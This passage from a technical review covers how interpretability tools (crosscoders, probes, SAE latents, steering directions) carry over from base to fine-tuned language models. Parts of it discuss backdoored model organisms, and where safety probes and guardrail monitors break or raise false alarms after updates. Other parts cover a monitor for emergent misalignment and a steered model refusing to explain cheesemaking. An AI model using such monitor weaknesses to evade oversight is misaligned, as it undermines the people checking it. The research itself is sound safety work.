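| Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base to chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical tuning | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further RL | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

These results support the view that post-training mostly reuses existing features, but the small totals also depend on the cut-off. Minder and colleagues applied the scaling test to the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms in Gemma. Both ratios were below 0.2 for 301 of them and below 0.6 for 2,035. There is no sharp line between a new feature and an old one that has become stronger. Activations in Gemma's chat model are also larger overall, which moves all its latents slightly towards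 the chat-only end.

BatchTopK is also biased, in favor of shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it displaces a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Giving each model a separate budget removed this bias and produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, so the number that passed the scaling test did not rise. The zeros in the last two rows may therefore mean only that the crosscoder left out weak new features.

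### What the chat-only latents contribute

Many of the 134 latents are easy to interpret. One fires when the user states something false, another when the user asks about the model's own experiences, and several respond to different reasons to refuse. When the researchers strengthened a latent that responds to harmful requests, the model at first refused to explain how to make cheese.

Minder and colleagues measured the latents' combined effect by adding the latents' chat-model contributions to the base model's layer 13 activations. They ran the result through the chat model's later layers and used KL divergence to compare its predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, but only 59% over full responses. In full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the chat model accounted for at least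 as much of the difference as its latents did. A list of chat-only latents therefore doesn't fully describe what chat training changed.

Much of the difference between the two models also occurs at the chat template's markers, where about 40% of the chat-only latents mainly fire. Using the chat model's activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents compared. The base model has probably had little training on these markers, so some "new" latents may reflect unfamiliar tokens more than any change in how the model processes ordinary text.

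Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that now fires on different inputs. Even when a chat-only latent passes the scaling test, it is known to be absent from the base model only on the tokens where it fires, and the base model might still use the same direction on other tokens.

### Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

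Ordinary crosscoders are least reliable when fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. A weak new feature barely reduces the reconstruction error, so common shared features take nearly all the places in the budget. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that concentrates on the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\big\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{start}})-(W^{\text{tuned}}-W^{\text{start}})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2$$

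Here the columns of $W$ are decoder vectors, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the latents that can differ between the models, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% capture what the models share and cannot contribute to this term. To make differences easier to find, the researchers also have both models answer ordinary prompts, then run each answer through both models.

The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual behaviour. Some treated a false fact as true, some gave reckless advice, one hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each model, they examined the three latents with the highest relative norms. Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that changed the trained behaviour in all ten cases. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, an earlier variant from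 Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded in six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four each, though the paper's list gives five for one of them.

To check for false alarms, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and all the relative norms were between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easier than it looks because the two copies have identical activations on any text, so the new term is smallest when the two decoders are equal. Comparing two models tuned on the same data with different random seeds would be a harder test, because they would differ slightly without having learned different behaviours.

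The most interesting result for the neuron basis is that adding a recovered direction to the starting model often produced the behaviour that only the tuned model had been trained to show. For example, one starting model began to endorse the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The cat-loving model was a partial exception, since its direction made the starting model talk about animals in general. The later layers of the starting models must already have responded to these directions in much the same way as those of the tuned models. By contrast, the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues studied had its effect only after reasoning training.

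Several other methods use activation differences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes SAEs trained on these differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that crosscoders may be too indirect for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense only if the two models' axes agree. If fine-tuning rotated every activation by 60 degrees, the difference would be as long as the activation itself, and most of it would reflect the rotation. The success of these methods is therefore indirect evidence that brief fine-tuning leaves the residual stream's axes largely in place.

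### Narrow tuning as a poor stand-in for chat tuning

Model organisms may make these methods look better than they are. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 of them, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after tuning and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages revealed the subject of the tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model tuned on false facts about baking, converting the average difference into tokens gave words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model write about cakes.

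An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the tuning for 91% of the model organisms, using at most five queries to the models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, using up to 50 queries. The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting: every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. In two of three models, removing the average difference improved predictions on ordinary text, as would be expected if the models had overfit.

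Tuning that resembled ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also weakened the traces, and even one unrelated document for every ten training documents made a clear difference. In some models, the mixing also left the false facts less firmly established. The researchers could still detect the narrow subject when they compared a narrowly tuned chat model with the original base model, even though that difference also includes all of chat training.

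Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes come from the same four types of model organism, so they are weak evidence of how well it would find the more varied and diffuse effects of chat training. Findings about neurons in narrowly tuned models may not carry over to chat training either. If narrow tuning adds a nearly constant vector $c$ to the residual stream, it shifts the input to neuron $i$ by about $k_i\cdot c$ on every text, almost as if training had changed the neuron's threshold, but chat training need not change neurons in this way.

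### Dedicated latents for models with different architectures

Crosscoders can also compare models that share no ancestry. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's latents and the shared ones. An exclusive latent's decoder for the other model is therefore zero by design, so the latent's relative norm is not evidence that the feature is unique to one model.

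To test exclusivity independently, the researchers fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then steer each model along its own version of a direction and have an AI judge rate how similar the effects are. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, dedicated latents scored as more exclusive than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. One Qwen latent controlled how closely the model followed Chinese government positions, and a Llama latent controlled claims of American superiority. But most exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. On artificial data, the method found more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false positives.

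The shared latents can be used to translate directions between two models whose axes are unrelated. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the shared latents whose Llama decoders were most similar to it, and averaged those latents' Qwen decoders. Steering Qwen along the averaged direction made it flatter the user too. The same procedure could in principle translate a direction from a base model to a tuned version whose residual stream had rotated.

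Dedicated latents have been less successful on pairs of base and fine-tuned models. In early experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are near-duplicates across the two parts of the dictionary reserved for one model each. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports better results for a model trained with RL to use software tools. The paper's phrase "single-neuron steering" appears to mean steering one latent of the crosscoder, not one neuron of the model.

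### From directions back to neurons

The base-to-chat crosscoders described here compare directions in the residual stream, so they can't detect reordered neurons any more than SAEs trained on the stream can. A shared latent also doesn't show which neurons write its direction, and fine-tuning could change which ones do without changing their summed output.

A researcher can connect neurons to latents with a dot product. When neuron $i$ fires with activation $m_i$, it adds $m_i\,(v_i\cdot d_j)$ along the direction of latent $j$, where $v_i$ is the neuron's value vector and $d_j$ is the latent's decoder, scaled to length 1. If $v_i$ and $d_j$ both stay nearly the same through fine-tuning, so does $v_i\cdot d_j$. But it can change a lot even when each vector has a high cosine with its old version. Suppose the two vectors start with a cosine of 0.5. If the value vector then turns by 8 degrees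 (a cosine of 0.99 with its old version) and the decoder by 26 degrees (0.9), their new cosine could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.90. A researcher therefore has to compute the dot products from the tuned model's own weights and decoders.

Training a crosscoder on a feed-forward layer's neuron activations would be more direct. Each decoder vector would have one entry per neuron, so a swap of two neurons would show up as two exchanged entries, and a rotation would show up as entries spread over many neurons.

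## Using base-model findings on deployed models

A tool built for a base model usually depends on only some parts of that model staying the same, so one tool can keep working after post-training while another fails.

### Neuron labels and entropy neurons

A neuron label stays correct only if the neuron's responses, or the weights the label came from, barely change. Nobody seems to have scored a full set of base-model labels on a chat model's activations. The closest evidence is that three-quarters of Davies's weight-based labels still held after instruction tuning, and that Le and Li's Vietnamese neurons still mattered in the chat model.

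Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models on factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. For confidence, they looked at individual neurons. Post-trained models tend to be more confident than their base models, and entropy neurons could be responsible. These neurons have long value vectors that hardly favour any token over another. They affect the final normalisation, which then scales down the scores of all tokens and makes the probabilities more even. Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest value vectors, then selected the ten with the lowest value of

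$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(v_i)=\mathrm{Var}_w\!\left(\frac{e_w\cdot v_i}{\lVert e_w\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}\right)$$

The researchers scored each neuron by the variance, across the vocabulary, of the cosine between its value vector and each token's output embedding. The base and post-trained models' lists of entropy neurons overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had very similar scores. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence after post-training.

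The result shows that these neurons kept their output weights, but they could still have contributed to the change in confidence. Both selection criteria use weights alone, so an entropy neuron that fires twice as strongly after post-training would still be on both lists. Confidence could change through activations alone, much as toxicity did after DPO. Switching off the listed neurons in both models would test this.

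### Probes for truthfulness and harmful requests

A linear probe computes a score $s=w\cdot x+b$ from an activation $x$. It works on another model only if the two classes are still separated along $w$. Changes at right angles to $w$ don't affect the score, so the activations can rotate somewhat without reducing the probe's accuracy.

Du and colleagues tested this with truthfulness. They gave models simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting directions were very similar in Llama-3.1-8B, its Instruct version and a version with only SFT. They used the direction both as a probe and for steering, which means adding it to the model's activations to change the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE" or back. The steering effect is the share of the largest possible change that the intervention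 achieved. If $P$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

$$\mathrm{IE}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}$$

The table compares the Instruct model's own direction with the base model's. In each row, the direction comes from the five other sets of statements.

| Statements | Probe accuracy, own / base direction | Steering effect, own / base direction |
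|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% / 95.9% | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% / 98.9% | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% / 92.2% | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% / 96.5% | 0.79 / 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 96.2% / 95.1% | 0.73 / 0.77 |
| Assorted facts | 82.5% / 80.9% | 0.62 / 0.66 |

The base direction did about as well as the model's own, and Mistral gave similar results. This is good evidence that the direction transfers, although the statements were short and every test used the same task.

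Probes can also transfer when the direction has moved noticeably. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that contain similar alarming words, then applied them without retraining to two successors of each model, one instruction-tuned and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The direction between the average activations of the two classes had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from another source.

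If the classes formed two round clouds and rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only cause of loss, the probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of their separation. This predicts 82 to 86% for the distilled models, but the probes kept 88 to 98%, so part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe. Distillation rotated directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by similar amounts, so the movement wasn't specific to safety.

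### Why other probes go stale

Other tests found frequent failures. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes trained on two instruct models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (which Duan calls "base" models), and retested them after further updates. Storing the weights in fewer bits lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit model, in 54%. Across all updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them.

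The difference from Tsatsos's results may come partly from the token positions the probes used. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of plain prompts, while Duan used the final token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the two kinds of position directly in six model families, using probes that detect whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. It measured separation as $d'$, the distance between the classes' average scores in units of their spread. On the tokens of the text itself, moving a probe between base and post-trained models lowered $d'$ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, it lowered $d'$ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers.

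Many of the probes on the text already had the highest measurable score, where a loss is hard to detect. But on short chat messages, where scores had room to fall, no model lost more than 0.16. Position isn't the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues also read the last token, at a layer with a strong truthfulness signal, and found almost no loss. Duan's figures cover six depths, some of which may suit a given probe poorly.

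A model may still contain the information that a failed probe was trained to detect. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. In a targeted test, a map fitted to pairs of old and new activations, without any labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a linear map plus a constant restored them. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the representation had stretched or sheared as well as rotated.

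Refusal training can also weaken probes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), safety probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8 to 10 points of AUC after small rounds of refusal fine-tuning. Duan, by contrast, found that a similar probe was stable, so what a probe detects does not reliably predict whether it will keep working.

RL doesn't guarantee stability either. Tsatsos found that activations in the available RL checkpoints had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the originals. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a frozen base-model probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during RL on a coding reward, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered only about half of the loss, so besides moving, the information had probably become harder to read linearly.

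### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUC measures only whether one class scores above the other. A deployed probe also needs a threshold, and training can shift every score without changing their order. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so the probe flags 1% of them. If an update raises all scores, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, AUC stays the same but the probe flags 15% of harmless prompts.

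Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found almost exactly this in public models. In the worst of 18 tests, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first phase. In the second phase, which used different kinds of update and prompt format, it at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by at least half in another. Moving from Qwen2.5-7B to its Instruct version changed the rate less than twofold, one of the milder cases.

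Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average, without new labels. Anyone who reuses a base-model probe should reset its threshold this way, even if its AUC looks unchanged. The sample of harmless prompts has to be large, because a 1% rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

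### Steering directions

Steering requires more than probing, because later layers must still respond to the added direction in the same way. The truthfulness direction met this requirement, but Du and colleagues found that the refusal directions of base and post-trained models had very low cosine similarity, and that the base model's direction had limited effect in post-trained models. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction came from the base model but caused backtracking only in the reasoning model.

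Much of the other evidence concerns transfer in the opposite direction, from the post-trained model back to the base. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) gave post-trained models instructions for a task and extracted directions that represent it. In three cases, adding these directions to the corresponding base model greatly improved accuracy, to nearly the level they produced in the post-trained model. In the OLMo 2 family, directions extracted from instructions became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, while the last RL stage hardly changed their effectiveness.

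Transfer was weaker for steering vectors trained to improve maths. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors from instruction-tuned and maths-tuned models gave related base models 28 to 74% of the improvement that vectors trained on the base models gave. These experiments show that a base model can respond to some directions taken from its descendants, but not that directions found in the base model will control a deployed one.

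### Trait directions as a monitor during fine-tuning

Fixed directions can also be useful for measuring how far a model has moved. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions come from their "base" models, which had already been instruction-tuned but had not yet had the narrow training.

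They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that embody it and five that contradict it, paired each with 30 questions, and took the normalised difference between the average activations, $d_t$. Every ten training steps, they averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured the movement along each direction:

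$$\Delta s_t^{(k)}=\big(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

Here $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average before fine-tuning and $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average at checkpoint $k$. A small regression model, trained on checkpoints from four other datasets, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The monitor flagged a checkpoint if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUC of 0.989. When it instead used seven directions for unrelated properties such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 43.9%.

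The monitor also distinguished dangerous changes in the activations from harmless ones. The researchers fine-tuned each model on risky answers about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training. But across the four models, the monitor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

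The monitor usually raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where misaligned behaviour crossed 6%, so it works better as a low-compute screening test than as an early warning. Its calibration transferred less well than its directions. When trained on LoRA runs, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints from full fine-tuning, although its AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93. Regression models of the same type, trained on the smaller models, missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibrating them on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

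The method requires weaker assumptions about the directions than steering does. The honesty direction doesn't have to keep representing honesty during training, as long as movement along it still predicts misbehaviour. The results therefore support using old directions for measurement, but they don't show that the directions kept their meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders

A base model's SAE directions usually still suit the chat model, but the labels on its latents can be wrong there because individual latents may fire on different tokens.

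Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report a result on detecting AI-written text that could be mistaken for further evidence of transfer. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B as a detector and built simpler classifiers from SAE latents. The table gives AUC, in percent, on text similar to the training data and on two sets of different text.

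| Detector | Similar text | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with ready-made SAEs | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Base model with further-trained SAEs | 97.8 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| Fine-tuned detector with SAEs trained on it | 99.5 | 83.1 | 91.7 |
| Fine-tuned detector alone | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |

Classifiers built on the base model did better on unfamiliar text, while those built on the fine-tuned detector did better on familiar text. The detector on its own is also weaker on unfamiliar text, so fine-tuning most likely specialised it too narrowly. The SAEs trained on it reproduced that weakness. This comparison doesn't test transfer, because nobody applied a base SAE to the fine-tuned detector. It still shows that a base model can be a better source of features than its tuned version for classifying text, rather than explaining the tuned model.

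Developers with enough resources can avoid much of the transfer problem. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot taken during post-training. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, the company used model diffing to track how the model's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training. Even with a matching SAE, much work remains because, as Anthropic notes, a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations. For the Opus 4.6 system card, its researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant groups.

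### Circuit maps and the location of facts

A circuit map remains useful after fine-tuning if the same components do the same jobs and receive similar inputs. In earlier tests, the main attention heads often stayed important, while the connections between them changed more.

Du and colleagues made a coarser kind of map for factual knowledge. They took pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". While the model processed the false one, they replaced its hidden state at one layer and token with the state from the true one. They then recorded how far the answer shifted towards "TRUE":

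$$M=\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map of where the relevant information was. The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements. One set came from the SFT data, so the similarity also held for statements used in post-training.

These correlations are less informative than they look. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, and the remaining peaks fell mainly on the subject, the object and the last token. Any model that can do the task might show peaks there. A comparison with an unrelated model would show how much of the agreement comes from the prompts. The maps also cover whole hidden states rather than individual neurons.

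Copying states between models gives stronger evidence. States copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, which is also evidence against a large rotation of the residual stream. States copied the other way often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones.

### Should base-model tools transfer directly?

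Pandere and colleagues argue that tools calibrated on base models "should transfer directly" to the instruct versions because tuning preserves the circuit they studied, but they did not test whether the tools transfer. The tests of probes and steering directions support a weaker claim. Many directions that represent the content of a text transfer, but the refusal direction, thresholds and the positions where a model forms its answer can all change.

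A model may also use preserved information differently after post-training. Laubrock trained probes to tell whether negated statements were true, and they did so almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected them. On authorship, post-training tended to make the answers worse even though the probes on the text still worked. A researcher who studied only the base model's representations would not have predicted either change.

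A base-model finding is a reasonable starting point, since it will often hold in the deployed model and takes less work to check than to rediscover. But similarity between two circuits isn't a reason to skip the check.

### A checking procedure

Suppose a researcher has labelled 50 neurons in one layer of a base model as responding to drug doses, and wants to use those labels to study a medical chat assistant fine-tuned from that model.

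A researcher can compare each neuron's weights by computing the cosine between the base and deployed versions of its input weights, gate and value vector. For example, if 48 of 50 neurons have cosines above 0.99 for all three and the other two have a cosine of 0.6 for one of them, those two need new labels. If most neurons have cosines near zero with the neuron at their own index, the researcher can run a matching algorithm to search the other indices. Close matches there mean that the neurons have changed places, perhaps because someone pruned the model, and the researcher only has to update the index numbers. If there are no close matches but the neurons respond to the same texts as before, the residual stream may have rotated. The researcher can test this by fitting one rotation between the two models' activations and applying it to the weights.

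To check whether neurons respond the same way in the base and deployed models, researchers can run both on the same medical conversations, in the assistant's chat template and with its own answers included, and correlate each neuron's activations. They can then repeat this with ordinary medical articles. If the weights match but the correlations are low on both kinds of text, earlier layers are probably sending the neurons different inputs. If the correlations are low only on conversations, the base model's labels may still hold for articles but not for the assistant's actual use. A judge should also test these labels, as with SAE latents.

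To check whether training changed which neurons rank highest, a researcher can first measure how much the ranking depends on the prompts. This takes two independent sets of a few hundred prompts about doses, A and B, and a list of the top 50 neurons for each set in each model. If the base model's two lists share 60% of their neurons, that is roughly the most overlap to expect between the base model and the assistant. If the base list for A then shares 57% with the assistant's list for B, training has made little difference beyond the choice of prompts. An overlap of 20% would mean that different neurons rank highest in the assistant, unless its own two lists also share only 20%. In that case, the assistant's ranking is too noisy to support a conclusion, and the researcher needs more prompts.

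A researcher can check whether the 50 neurons still have the same effect by repeating one intervention in both models: fixing the neurons at their average activations and measuring the drop in accuracy on dose questions. The same test should be run on several random sets of 50 neurons from that layer. If, for example, accuracy falls by 12 points in the base model and 10 in the assistant, but by at most 1 point for the random sets, the neurons still have much the same effect. If it falls by only 1 point in the assistant, the researcher should also try raising the neurons' activations. If that changes the answers, the neurons still have an effect, but other neurons can probably do the same job when these are fixed. If it doesn't, later layers have probably stopped using these neurons' output. In both cases, the labels may still describe what activates the neurons, but fixing their activations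 is no longer a way to control the assistant.
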